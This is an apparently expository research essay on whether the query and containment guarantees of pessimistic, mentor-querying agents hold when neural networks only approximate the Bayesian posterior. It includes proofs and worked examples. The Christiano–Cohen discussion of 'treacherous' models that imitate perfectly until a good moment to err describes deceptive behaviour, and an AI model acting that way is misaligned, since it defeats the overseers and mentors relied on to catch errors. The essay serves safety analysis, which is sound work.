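# Whether query guarantees for pessimistic agents survive approximate Bayesian inference in neural networks

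## Agents that ask a mentor when plausible models disagree

A pessimistic agent is a learning program that keeps many models of its environment and judges each course of action by the worst result that any plausible model predicts. It can also let a mentor, which is a trusted person or policy, choose the action, and each time it does so is called a query. The idea comes from AI safety research. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, start from the problem that nobody can forbid every bad outcome in a complex environment, because nobody can list them all. An agent that avoids anything unprecedented would avoid many failures that its designers never thought of.

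An agent too cautious to try anything new learns little, and the mentor compensates for this. Cohen and Hutter proved that their agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor while the probability of a query falls to zero. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) proves related results for an agent that only imitates the mentor, there called the demonstrator. Both proofs assume that the agent weighs its models exactly as Bayes' rule requires, which no large neural network does. In a 2020 forum post, also titled *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen warned that researchers might never find workable approximations "without ruining the safety results".

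### Weighing models by Bayes' rule

The agent begins by giving each model $\nu$ a prior weight $w(\nu)$, the probability that this model is the true one before any data come in. The weights sum to one. When data $D$ arrive, Bayes' rule multiplies each prior weight by the probability that the model gave to those data, then divides by the total so that the weights sum to one again:

$$w(\nu \mid D) = \frac{w(\nu)\,\nu(D)}{\sum_{\nu'} w(\nu')\,\nu'(D)}$$

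Suppose a machine has a lever that sometimes releases a token, and an agent has three models of it. The first pull releases a token and the second releases nothing. After updating on these pulls, the agent has a posterior, which gives a probability for each model.

| Model | Chance of a token per pull | Prior weight | Weight after the first pull | Weight after both pulls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.33 |
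| B | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.54 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Bayes mixture's forecast of a token on the next pull | | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.58 |

For the first pull, the products are 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for A, 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 for B and 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 for C. They add up to 0.62, and dividing each by 0.62 gives the new weights. The agent would also have forecast 0.62 beforehand by averaging the three models' predictions according to their weights. That average is the Bayes mixture. So the denominator in Bayes' rule is the probability that the mixture gave to what then happened, which is easy to compute for three models but very hard to compute for a neural network.

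One released token cuts model C's weight to nearly zero, and one failure to release a token quadruples it. A model's weight reaches exactly zero only if something happens to which the model assigned probability zero, and the weight then stays at zero permanently.

### The agent that seeks reward

Cohen and Hutter's agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 at every step. Each of its world-models uses the history so far and the next action to assign probabilities to the next observation and reward. The environment may depend on the whole history and need never return to an earlier state. The agent can have infinitely many world-models, provided that they fit in a numbered list. The true environment must be on that list with positive prior weight, an assumption called realizability.

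The agent considers only a top set of the world-models on that list. It ranks the models by posterior weight and adds them from the top until their combined weight exceeds a fixed fraction β. With β = 0.9 in the token example, the top set after the first pull is A and B, which together hold 0.97 of the weight. After the second pull, B and A together hold only 0.87, so C returns to the set.

The value of a policy in a world-model is the reward that the agent can expect from following it there, with distant rewards counting for less and the whole scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Writing $V_\nu^\pi$ for the value of policy $\pi$ in world-model $\nu$, and $\mathcal{M}^\beta$ for the top set, the agent follows

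$$\pi^\beta = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^\beta} V_\nu^\pi$$

The agent scores each policy by its lowest value under any model in the top set, then picks the policy with the highest score. That highest score is the pessimistic value, $Y$.

The agent decides whether to ask in a separate calculation. It also keeps a posterior over mentor-models, which are policies the mentor might be following, and updates it only on the steps where the mentor acted. At each step it samples one world-model and one mentor-model in proportion to their posterior weights, and computes the value $X$ of that mentor-model in that world-model. It then draws a positive random number $Z$ and queries the mentor if $X > Y + Z$. If $Z$ is uniform between 0 and 2, for instance, a possible gain of $g$ from letting the mentor act leads to a query with probability $g/2$, so even small possible gains sometimes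 prompt a query.

The agent also asks whenever $Y = 0$, which happens when every available policy has a value of zero in at least one plausible world-model. Much of the safety argument depends on this rule. For many events that have never happened, the list contains a zero-reward variant of the true environment. This variant is identical to the true environment until the event occurs, and gives zero reward forever afterwards. While it is in the top set, any action that triggers the event has a pessimistic value of zero. The agent will prefer any action with a higher value, and will ask if there is none. Cohen and Hutter require real rewards to stay above some positive minimum, which prevents this rule from triggering forever.

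### The agent that imitates

The imitator of Cohen and colleagues has no reward. Its models are candidate policies for the demonstrator, each giving a probability to every action, and realizability now means that the demonstrator's true policy is among them. The top set follows a different rule, under which a model is included if its posterior weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it. If A, B and C were demonstrator models with the weights in the table, α = 0.1 would admit A and B after the first observation and all three after the second. The imitator becomes more cautious as α gets smaller, whereas the reward-seeker becomes more cautious as β gets larger. Cohen and colleagues advise setting α a few orders of magnitude below the prior weight of the true demonstrator, which the programmers will have to estimate.

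The imitator then gives each action $a$ the lowest probability that any model in the top set $\Pi^\alpha$ gives it, and whatever is missing from a total of one becomes the probability of a query, $\theta_q$:

$$p(a) = \min_{\pi \in \Pi^\alpha} \pi(a), \qquad \theta_q = 1 - \sum_a p(a)$$

If the models agree, the minimum probabilities sum to one and the imitator always acts for itself. Any disagreement opens a gap.

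The posterior concerns the demonstrator's choices, so it changes only on steps where the demonstrator chose. An imitator that stops asking therefore stops learning. If it stopped because of a mistake in its weights, it will get no further evidence to correct that mistake.

### One step, worked through

A delivery robot, for example, can use the ramp or the stairs, and each choice counts as a complete plan. The robot has two world-models, with posterior weights 0.7 and 0.3, and β = 0.95, so both are in the top set.

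| | Sturdy-wheels model (weight 0.7) | Fragile-wheels model (weight 0.3) | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.5 |
| Stairs | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.1 |

An agent that maximized the average would take the stairs. The pessimistic agent compares the values in the last column and takes the ramp, with $Y = 0.5$. Suppose it is sure that the mentor would take the stairs. With probability 0.7 it draws the sturdy-wheels model and gets $X = 0.9$, which is 0.4 more than $Y$, so it queries the mentor with probability 0.2. With probability 0.3 it draws the fragile-wheels model, where the mentor's plan is worth only 0.1, and does not query. The overall probability of a query is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. If both plans had been worth zero in the fragile-wheels model, the agent would certainly have queried the mentor.

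Now suppose the robot is an imitator with two models of its demonstrator. One assigns probability 0.7 to the ramp and 0.3 to the stairs; the other assigns 0.4 and 0.6. The robot takes each route with the lower of its two probabilities, 0.4 for the ramp and 0.3 for the stairs, and asks with the remaining probability of 0.3. With only two models, this remainder equals their total variation distance, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.

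*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates why an agent would use a minimum instead of an average. The members of a committee hold different theories, all equally compatible with the data, and one unknown member is right. A vote can go wrong because the correct member may be in the minority, but following whichever member predicts the most harm cannot underestimate the danger. This argument requires the correct member to be on the committee, which for the two agents means that the true model must be in the top set.

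### Ignorance and noise

Disagreement between models is a sign of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of data. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the world, and *JUCAL* (2026) describes it as what would remain for someone who knew the true probabilities perfectly. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the usual example of a fair coin, where no further training data would improve on a forecast of 50%. The boundary between the two depends on how one describes the situation. Someone who knew the full physical state of a tossed coin could beat chance, so *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) treats the distinction as clear only within a chosen model of analysis. For the pessimistic agents, the distinction is defined relative to their list of models.

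An agent should ask for help because of ignorance, not noise, since a mentor can reduce only the ignorance. The Bayes mixture does not separate the two. Suppose two equally weighted models of the demonstrator both give the ramp and the stairs probability 0.5. The mixture is 50–50, and the minimum probabilities across the models sum to one, so the imitator does not ask. The demonstrator does seem to choose at random. Now suppose one model gives the ramp 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1. The mixture is again 50–50, but the minimum probabilities are 0.1 and 0.1, so the imitator asks with probability 0.8. The query rule depends on the disagreement between the models, which averaging discards. The output of a single trained network has the same defect, because it is one set of probabilities with no record of how many different sets would have fitted the data.

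### Why large networks need stand-ins

In a neural network, a model is one setting of the parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. (Engineers also call these numbers weights, but they are different from the prior and posterior weights of models.) Bayes' rule applies as before, and the numerator is easy to compute for any one setting, but the denominator is a sum over every possible setting. For a network with just one million parameters, each stored in 16 bits, that sum has $2^{16{,}000{,}000}$ terms.

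Even the idealized agent has a milder version of this problem, since its list of models may be infinite. Cohen and Hutter give an algorithm that works through the list in order of prior weight. A model's unnormalized posterior weight is its prior weight times the probability it assigned to the data, so it can't exceed the prior weight. The total prior weight of the unexamined models therefore limits their combined unnormalized posterior weight, and the algorithm stops once that limit is low enough to settle which models belong in the top set. This is practical when a few simple models hold most of the prior weight. The standard prior for neural networks, a Gaussian over all the parameters, spreads its weight so thinly that the algorithm would not come close to stopping.

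One can also try to sample from the posterior, which does not require computing the denominator. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, did this carefully for small image and text classifiers. They used 512 of Google's TPU chips, and a single sample could take tens of thousands of passes through the training data. Sampling now takes far less compute. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, estimate that it takes roughly as much as ordinary training once each run has a good starting point. They also say that typical uses still involve only millions of parameters, and the largest experiment in their comparison sampled 218 million of the 8 billion parameters in the language model Llama 3. A sampler also returns only finitely many parameter settings, which may miss regions that the exact posterior covers.

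Ordinary training produces one setting of the network's weights. In the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), the forum post that announced the imitator, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano compared the search for a neural network to a search for the single most probable hypothesis. If the top set has only one member, there is no disagreement within it, so an imitator built on it would never ask for help.

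Practitioners therefore use stand-ins for the posterior:

- A deep ensemble is several networks trained separately from different random starts, as *Flowing with Confidence* (2026) describes it, and their disagreement serves as the measure of epistemic uncertainty.
- A variational approximation is a simple distribution over the parameters, fitted to be as close as possible to the posterior.
- A Laplace approximation is a Gaussian centered on one trained solution, with its width taken from the curvature of the loss there; *Self-Supervised Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reviews it alongside the variational kind.

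Any of these may be used with a temperature $T$, which means raising the posterior to the power $1/T$. When $T$ is below 1, the result is a cold posterior, which is sharper than the exact one. *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (Wenzel et al., 2020) found that cold posteriors improved predictions.

However, the query rules depend on disagreement among plausible models, not on good predictions. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) say that how to approximate the pessimistic imitator with a feasible amount of compute is an open question. They hesitate to endorse an ensemble where catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the relevant peaks of the posterior.

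### Two ways to fail

The robot at the foot of the stairs might have an approximate posterior that shows less uncertainty than the exact one. A temperature of 1/4, for example, would change the weights from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.97 and 0.03. The sturdy-wheels model then exceeds β = 0.95 on its own, so the fragile-wheels model drops out of the top set. The pessimistic value rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the robot takes the stairs, and the chance of a query falls from 0.14 to zero. If the wheels are in fact fragile, nothing in the robot's calculation indicates this. Does an agent with approximate weights still ask when it should? For exact weights, the answer rests on a containment guarantee, the theorem that the true model probably never leaves the top set.

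The opposite error is a posterior that is too wide. For example, the imitating robot might keep a third model of its demonstrator that exact updating would have discarded long ago. If this model gives the ramp probability 0.05 and the stairs 0.95, the minimum probabilities become 0.05 and 0.3, and the chance of a query rises from 0.3 to 0.65. If the approximation never discards that model, the robot will keep asking at that rate however often the demonstrator answers. With exact weights, the limited-querying guarantee ensures that the probability of a query shrinks toward zero.

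An agent's query rate has to be assessed together with its other guarantees. An agent that never asks has the lowest possible query rate, and Cohen and colleagues observe that an imitator that always asked would trivially satisfy their other results.

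## What the query theorems promise and where they use the exact posterior

Cohen and colleagues proved the limited-querying and containment guarantees for the same imitator with the same α. Let $w$ be the prior weight of the demonstrator's true policy $\pi^d$, $|\mathcal{A}|$ the number of available actions, $\theta_t$ the probability of a query at step $t$, and $\Pi^\alpha_t$ the top set at that step. The limited-querying guarantee is

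$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\theta_t^3\right] \le \frac{|\mathcal{A}|}{\alpha^3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right)$$

and the containment guarantee is

$$P\left(\pi^d \in \Pi^\alpha_t \text{ for all } t\right) \ge 1-\frac{\alpha}{w}$$

The cubes of the query probabilities can have a finite sum only if the probabilities shrink toward zero, but they may shrink slowly. If $\theta_t$ were $1/\sqrt{t}$, the cubes would have a finite sum, yet the imitator would ask about 2,000 times in the first million steps and would never stop asking permanently. Containment is a stronger kind of guarantee because "for all $t$" is inside the probability, so a single number covers the agent's whole lifetime. Halving α halves the chance that containment fails but multiplies the bound on querying by eight.

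### What containment is good for

While $\pi^d$ is in the top set, the minimum probability with which the imitator takes an action on its own cannot exceed the demonstrator's probability of taking it. Queries add $\theta_t$ times the demonstrator's probability, so the imitator's total probability of an action $a$ is at most

$$(1+\theta_t)\,\pi^d(a)$$

At any one step, the imitator at most doubles the demonstrator's probability of taking an action, and it never takes an action that the demonstrator would never take. Both guarantees require the exact minimum over the top set. If the imitator checked only part of the top set and missed the true policy, the minimum it found could be higher than $\pi^d(a)$.

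These factors multiply over many steps. Cohen and colleagues used them to show that an event very unlikely under the demonstrator stays unlikely under the imitator, as long as the environment responds to an action the same way whoever chose it. The bound is loose because, as the event's probability under the demonstrator falls, the upper limit on its probability under the imitator falls only as a power of the logarithm. In the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Christiano asked about keeping the risk of catastrophe within a small factor of the demonstrator's. Cohen thought this was achievable but had not proved it, and was 75% confident that the weakness lay in the proof technique, not the algorithm.

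### Why the true model stays in the top set

The token machine from earlier shows the main idea of the proof. Suppose model B, which gives each pull a 0.5 chance of a token, is true. Its prior weight is 0.30, and the inverse is 3.33.

| Next pull | True chance | B's new weight | Inverse of B's new weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 0.5 | 0.242 | 4.13 |
| No token | 0.5 | 0.395 | 2.53 |
| Average | | 0.318 | 3.33 |

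The weight of the true model rises on average with the pull. The inverse of that weight is a martingale, meaning that its average after the pull is exactly the same as before.

This is no accident of the numbers. When an outcome $x$ follows the data $D$, Bayes' rule multiplies the inverse weight of the true model $\mu$ by $\xi(x \mid D)/\mu(x \mid D)$, where $\xi$ is the forecast of the Bayes mixture. Since the true model generates the data, $x$ occurs with probability $\mu(x \mid D)$. The expected multiplier is therefore

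$$\sum_x \mu(x \mid D)\,\frac{\xi(x \mid D)}{\mu(x \mid D)} = \sum_x \xi(x \mid D) = 1$$

If the true model gives some outcomes zero probability, the sum has fewer terms and may be less than one, which only helps. On steps where the demonstrator does not act, the imitator's posterior and the inverse weight do not change.

A gambler who starts with $m$ dollars in a fair game, and cannot go into debt, has at most an $m/M$ chance of ever holding $M$ dollars. This is Doob's martingale inequality, also known as Ville's inequality. Cohen and Hutter explain it with a share whose price is a martingale. If the price had a chance above $1/c$ of reaching $c$ times its starting value, a buyer could profit on average by selling at that price. The inverse of the true model's weight starts at $1/w$, so the chance that it ever reaches $1/\alpha$, meaning that the weight falls to $\alpha$, is at most $\alpha/w$.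 For model B, the chance that the weight ever falls from 0.30 to 0.003 is at most 1%.

The combined weight of any group of models is at most one, so any model with weight above α meets the imitator's condition for the top set, which completes the proof of containment.

The cancellation of $\mu$ depends on realizability, which means that the model that generates the data must be one of the models on the list. Suppose the machine released a token on 70% of pulls, a rate that no model on the list predicts. The weights would still settle almost entirely on model B, because 0.5 fits such data better than 0.9 or 0.1, and the disagreement would disappear even though model B is wrong.

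The multiplier must also be the exact ratio of the mixture's forecast to the true model's forecast. If an approximation understates the true model's weight by a small factor at each step, the game is no longer fair, so the inequality doesn't apply.

An incomplete search of the model class breaks containment only if it misses the true model. Missing some of the true model's rivals makes the denominator in Bayes' rule too small, so the true model's computed weight is too large and containment is safer. But nobody knows in advance which model is true, so to guarantee finding it, the search has to cover every model with enough weight to matter.

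### Why the imitator's queries become rare

Containment alone would be easy to achieve with a top set that never shrank. The proof that querying is limited must show that the members of the top set come to agree, and it uses the posterior more heavily.

Cohen and colleagues begin with a simpler learner that sees every outcome. At each step they take the $n$ models with the most posterior weight and average their predictions by weight. They prove that the squared errors of this average, added up over all future time, have an expected total of at most $6/w+3$. The key quantity is the sum of the $n$ largest products of prior weight and likelihood:

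$$\rho_n(D) = \text{the sum of the } n \text{ largest values of } w(\nu)\,\nu(D)$$

The sum $\rho_n$ is at least $w\,\mu(D)$, because the true model is on the list, and at most $\xi(D)$, because the mixture adds up the same products over all models. Under a proper probability distribution, the probabilities of the possible continuations of $D$ add up to exactly the probability of $D$, but the values of $\rho_n$ add up to slightly more than $\rho_n(D)$ whenever the top-ranked models differ between continuations. In the sum of these excesses over time, each intermediate term appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel and leave at most $1/w$.

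The next step bounds the error of each model in the average. A model in the top set holds at least a share α of the combined weight of itself and the models ranked above it. If its prediction is wrong by some amount, either the average that includes it or the average over only the models ranked above it must be wrong by at least about α times that amount. Squaring gives a factor of $1/\alpha^2$. At most $1/\alpha$ models can hold a share that large, which gives the remaining factor of $1/\alpha$.

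An imitator learns only when it asks, which it does with probability $\theta_t$. This multiplies the squared disagreement $\theta_t^2$ by another $\theta_t$, which is why the theorem concerns $\theta_t^3$. Averaging over the actions contributes the factor $|\mathcal{A}|$.

The argument again assumes realizability, which it uses for the lower limit $w\,\mu(D)$. It also needs exact rankings and exact shares. If an approximation gives a discarded model a share α that the exact posterior would not, nothing bounds that model's errors, and the imitator may keep querying indefinitely. The cancellation over time also requires the weights at each step to be the Bayesian update of the previous step's weights. A method that fits a new approximate posterior from scratch after each batch of data does not meet this requirement, even if each posterior looks reasonable alone.

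### Events that have never happened

The reward-seeking agent has its own safety theorem, which Cohen and Hutter named Probably Respecting Precedent. Let $E$ be some event, such as the agent disabling a particular alarm. With probability at least

$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w}$$

the agent never makes $E$ happen for the first time. If $E$ does happen, the mentor's action caused it. Here $w$ is the prior weight of the true environment $\mu$. The constant $c_E$ is the prior weight of the zero-reward variant for $E$, written $\mu_E$, divided by $w$. The designers need not know how to describe $E$, or even be able to recognize it.

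The proof follows the variant through the agent's calculation:

1. The variant must be on the agent's list. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by putting every world-model on the list that a computer can run within certain limits of time and memory, and by requiring that a check for $E$ fit within those limits.
2. Until $E$ happens, $\mu$ and $\mu_E$ give the same probability to everything the agent observes. Bayes' rule multiplies both weights by the same number, so the variant always has exactly $c_E$ times the weight of the true environment.
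3. The inverse weight of the true environment is a martingale whatever policy the agent follows. By the inequality above, that weight stays above $(1-\beta)/c_E$ forever, except with probability at most $(1-\beta)/(c_E w)$. The variant's weight then stays above $1-\beta$.
4. The top set holds more than β of the total weight, which leaves less than $1-\beta$ outside it. The variant is too heavy to be outside.
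5. With the variant in the top set, any plan that would trigger $E$ at once has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses another plan or asks the mentor.

If the true environment has prior weight 0.01 and an event has $c_E=0.001$, a 1% chance of failure requires $1-\beta$ to be one ten-millionth. The constant $c_E$ also differs between events. Under a prior that halves a program's weight with each extra bit of length, an event that takes 100 more bits to describe has a $c_E$ of about $10^{-30}$. The β that counts as "sufficiently pessimistic" therefore depends on the event, and Cohen and Hutter's theorem does not provide one moderate β that covers them all.

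Two of the five steps look especially hard for an approximate agent. Observations before $E$ cannot distinguish the variant from the truth, so the variant's weight relative to the truth depends only on the prior. A procedure that searches for models by how well they fit the data can therefore miss it. The last step relies on an exact minimum and on a value of exactly zero. An agent that estimated the variant's value at 0.001, and every other plan's worst case at 0.0005, would trigger the event without asking. Realizability here requires the list to contain not only the truth but also a variant for each event the designers want the agent to avoid.

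If the mentor would never take a certain action, taking it can count as the event. As β approaches one, the probability that the agent ever takes such an action approaches zero, provided a check for it fits within the limits. The agent may still behave differently from the mentor. Cohen and Hutter describe a mentor who flips a fair coin to choose between heads, which earns a reward of 1, and tails, which earns 1/2. In the long run, the agent chooses heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is, so an observer could tell it apart from the mentor.

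### The reward-seeker's queries

For this agent, the limited-querying guarantee holds with probability one, but Cohen and Hutter give no rate. An agent that asked at every step for a thousand years could still satisfy the theorem. They write that, to their knowledge, nobody has found finite performance bounds for agents in environments this general, except for bounds on predicting the results of the agent's own policy. No limit on the total reward lost during learning is possible, because the environment may contain traps that the agent can't escape, whatever it later learns.

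The proof starts from the fact that, under Bayesian learning, every model on the list in the long run either loses all its weight or comes to agree with the truth about what the agent will observe. The remaining models' weights add up to one, so the top set eventually contains only models that correctly predict what the agent will observe given how it actually behaves. These models can still be wrong about what would happen if the mentor acted more often.

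Suppose some pair of a world-model and a mentor-model kept its weight and went on predicting much more reward than the agent was getting. The agent would keep sampling this pair with at least some fixed probability, and so would keep querying the mentor. From these queries it would learn what the mentor does and what follows, first over one step, then two, then three. The predicted gain would have to lie further and further in the future, where discounting shrinks it toward zero. So the value $X$ of the sampled pair cannot keep exceeding the pessimistic value $Y$ by any fixed amount. The agent queries when $X > Y + Z$, and $Z$ is always positive, so the probability of meeting this condition keeps falling. The agent also queries when $Y=0$, but this eventually stops happening because $Y$ approaches a true value that the minimum reward keeps above zero.

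This reasoning assumes that pairs are drawn from the exact posterior. If a sampler never returned the promising pair, the agent could stop asking before it had learned what the mentor could achieve. The agent might also never stop asking if the sampler kept returning a pair that exact updating would have discarded.

### A travel agency with half a million models

Cohen and colleagues tested the imitator on a problem small enough for exact inference. The demonstrator is a travel agency employee who orders restaurants for three clients. Each order specifies yes or no for four features: many vegetarian dishes, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local specialties and photogenic food. For each client and each feature, the employee says yes with a fixed probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1. There are therefore twelve unknown probabilities with three possible values each, or $3^{12} = 531{,}441$ models. The 17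 actions are the 16 possible orders and doing nothing when no client needs a restaurant.

A client quits if the record of past orders makes some wrong set of probabilities more than 100 times as likely as the right one. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, with $\alpha = 10^{-14}$, the imitator asked the employee 487 ± 53 times per run, and no client quit. Some client wants a restaurant at three of every eight steps, so the imitator handled about 96% of the orders alone.

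Comparing this with the theorems requires the prior weight of the true model. The posterior that Cohen and colleagues print for one run shows that the prior was uniform. The employee had ordered for the second client 44 times and had asked for a Michelin star every time. The posterior weights of the values 2/3 and 1/3, relative to that of the value 1, were exactly $(2/3)^{44}$ and $(1/3)^{44}$, so all three values must have started with equal weight. This gives $w = 1/531{,}441$. The table below shows the resulting guarantees, with two larger values of α added.

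| α | Chance that containment ever fails, at most | Bound on the sum of cubed query probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-14}$ (the value used) | $5 \times 10^{-9}$ | $2 \times 10^{50}$ |
| $w/100$ | 0.01 | $3 \times 10^{31}$ |
| $w/10$ | 0.1 | $3 \times 10^{28}$ |

Containment is excellent, but the bound on querying is worthless. An imitator that asked at every step would reach a sum of only 32,768, and it would have to keep asking for $2 \times 10^{50}$ steps to contradict the theorem. The bound on unlikely events has the same problem. For a run of this length, it applies only to events whose probability under the employee is below about $e^{-6 \times 10^{19}}$.

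A better choice of α would not make the bound useful. For a fixed acceptable risk that containment fails, α has to be proportional to $w$, and the bound grows as $1/w^4$. With 17 actions and a 1% risk, the bound would be about 600 million even if the prior weight of the truth were nearly one. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on $w$ disappointing and do not know whether a better rate is possible.

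The observed number of queries can be explained without the bound. Suppose the employee says yes to a feature with probability 2/3, and a rival model puts this probability at 1/3. Each yes halves the rival's weight relative to the truth, and each no doubles it. Since yes is twice as common, the rival's relative weight halves every three orders on average. Falling by a factor of $10^{14}$ takes about 46.5 halvings, or about 140 orders. That makes 420 orders for three clients. Most of the remaining gap to 487 arises because each client's total depends on the slowest of its four features. In this example, the number of queries grows with the logarithm of $1/\alpha$, not with the cube of $1/\alpha$.

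After those 44 orders with a Michelin star, a model that puts the chance of a star at 2/3 still has a relative weight of about $2 \times 10^{-8}$, far above α, so it stays in the top set. A model with one wrong value for the local specialties also stays in the top set. Keeping these models makes the imitator cautious, and it places one particular order with probability 0.11, where the employee would place it with probability 0.22.

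### When queries must grow as 1/w

Christiano's example, in the same forum thread, shows that no proof can turn this logarithm into a general theorem. The example has $N$ equally weighted models of a deterministic demonstrator, only one of them right, and $N$ decisions to make. At one decision, which nobody can identify in advance, all the wrong models predict the same catastrophic action and only the true model predicts the correct one. At each of the other decisions, a different wrong model predicts an incorrect action, while all the rest predict the correct one.

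At every decision, all but one of the models agree, and the imitator cannot know whether the exception is the true model. If it follows the majority even once without asking, that may be the fatal decision. It therefore has to ask about $N$ times, which equals $1/w$ because $w=1/N$. Cohen pointed out that the decisions are not quite alike, because each answer eliminates a model, but accepted the conclusion and added that the proved bound is even worse than $1/w$.

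If the travel agency had been like Christiano's example, the imitator would have needed half a million queries instead of 487, because each ordinary answer in that example removes only one wrong model, while each of the employee's answers counts against many. The Bayes mixture would make few errors even in Christiano's example, because its total error grows only with the logarithm of $1/w$, but one of those errors would be the catastrophe.

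Cohen considered the example unrealistic as a description of a whole learning process. Most early observations would contradict at least half of the models with more weight than the true model, so the true model's weight would at first grow exponentially. To use this early growth, the paper suggests having the demonstrator choose every action for an initial period and treating the resulting posterior as the new prior. The number of queries would then grow linearly with a different ratio, the weight of treacherous models divided by the weight of the true model. Cohen and Christiano call a model treacherous if it imitates perfectly until a good moment to err.

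They disagreed about the size of this ratio. Christiano would not be surprised if, among models a trillion bits long, the intended one needed 100 more bits to specify than an effective treacherous one. An overhead linear in the ratio would then be a factor of about $10^{30}$. Cohen expected the treacherous model to be longer, since it has to compute the truth and also when to depart from it. Christiano replied that a part of a program need not be simpler than the whole, because a short program can generate a longer one and run it. The thread did not settle the question, and the answer depends on the prior.

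The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy proposed a different query rule in the same thread, for two actions and deterministic models. It assumes that the true model has prior weight at least δ, that the treacherous models have total prior weight at most ε, and that any prediction made without treacherous models is safe. The agent adds up the prior weight of the surviving models that predict each action, and queries only if both totals are positive and differ by at most ε. Early queries remove about half of the remaining weight, and later ones remove at least one model of weight δ, so the number of queries is on the order of $\log(1/\varepsilon)+\varepsilon/\delta$. With $\varepsilon=10^{-7}$ and $\delta=10^{-9}$, this is a little over a hundred, compared with a billion for $1/\delta$. Christiano agreed that the rule solves the problem for deterministic demonstrators, and expected roughly $(\varepsilon/\delta)^2$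 queries for random ones. To use the rule, someone must know ε and δ, and the agent must compare total weights to within ε.

### From a list of models to a neural network

All these results assume a countable set of models, so that each can have a positive prior weight. Neural networks are usually described by continuous parameters, and a Gaussian prior over these gives any single setting a weight of zero. If the settings that compute the true function have zero total weight, then $w=0$. The inverse weight is then infinite before any data arrive, so there is no fair game to analyze, and both $\alpha/w$ and $24/w$ are infinite.

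Computers store parameters with finite precision, so the list is finite again. For the network with a million 16-bit parameters, a uniform prior gives each setting a weight of $2^{-16{,}000{,}000}$, or about $10^{-4{,}816{,}480}$. Many settings compute the same function, and their weights add up. For example, reordering 1,000 interchangeable units in one layer gives about $10^{2{,}568}$ equivalent settings, but that barely changes an exponent in the millions. Even if 99% of the bits made no difference to the function, $w$ would be $2^{-160{,}000}$, and the bound on querying would exceed $10^{192{,}000}$.

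The implied number of queries might be far smaller. If every three answers halved the weight of each wrong model, as they did for the rival model at the travel agency, an α near $2^{-160{,}000}$ would require roughly half a million answers, which is a lot but conceivable. If the wrong models behaved as in Christiano's example, no number of queries would be enough. For exact inference over a network's parameters, then, containment remains meaningful when α is small enough, but the number of queries depends on how the wrong functions differ from the right one, and the theorem assumes nothing about that difference.

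A small region around the true parameter setting can have a reasonable weight even when the parameters are continuous, but the proof does not carry over directly from a single setting to a region. A region's inverse weight is a martingale if the data come from the average prediction of the region's members. Real data come from the truth, which differs slightly from that average at each step, so the expected multiplier on the inverse weight need not be one. How fast the discrepancy accumulates depends on how closely the region's predictions match the truth.

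The same difficulty arises if no setting is exactly right. Cohen and Hutter can call realizability innocuous when the list contains every computable world-model. A network of fixed size is a much smaller class, and the success of cold posteriors is one reason to suspect that the assumption fails there. A larger class is more likely to include the truth but usually gives it less weight. Cohen and colleagues accept that a computational model of a demonstrator will never match the real one perfectly. They find it plausible that if the best approximation on the list rarely causes a certain bad event, the imitator will rarely cause it either, but they leave the proof to others.

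## How much posterior error the guarantees tolerate

Suppose now that the true model is on the list and only the weights are wrong. Write $p(\nu)$ for a model's exact posterior weight given the data so far, and $q(\nu)$ for its approximate weight. The agent builds its top set from $q$. The exact weight $p$ is used only for comparison, so nobody has to compute it. Cohen and colleagues and Cohen and Hutter analyzed only exact weights. The derivations below that concern the pessimistic agents are short, unpublished extensions of the two papers' proofs, with the steps written out so that readers can check them.

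### If the truth keeps a fixed share of its weight

Suppose the approximation always gives the true policy $\pi^d$ at least a fraction $c$ of its exact weight, so that $q(\pi^d) \ge c\,p(\pi^d)$ at every step. The imitator admits any model with a weight of at least α. It can therefore lose the true policy only if $q(\pi^d)$ falls below α, which requires $p(\pi^d)$ to fall below $\alpha/c$. The inverse of the exact weight is a martingale however the agent decides when to ask, so the earlier inequality still applies:

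$$P\left(\pi^d \text{ ever leaves the top set}\right) \le \frac{\alpha}{c\,w}$$

At the travel agency, an approximation with $c = 0.01$ would raise the limit on this risk from $5 \times 10^{-9}$ to $5 \times 10^{-7}$. Designers who know $c$ can cancel the effect by multiplying α by $c$. With α 100 times smaller, the imitator needs about 20 more orders per client to discard a wrong model whose relative weight halves every three orders.

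The earlier limit on the imitator's actions also holds as long as the true policy is in the top set, however wrong the other weights are. For the reward-seeking agent, the zero-reward variant is the model that must keep its weight. If it does, the chance that this agent ever causes the event $E$ for the first time is at most $(1-\beta)/(c\,c_E\,w)$.

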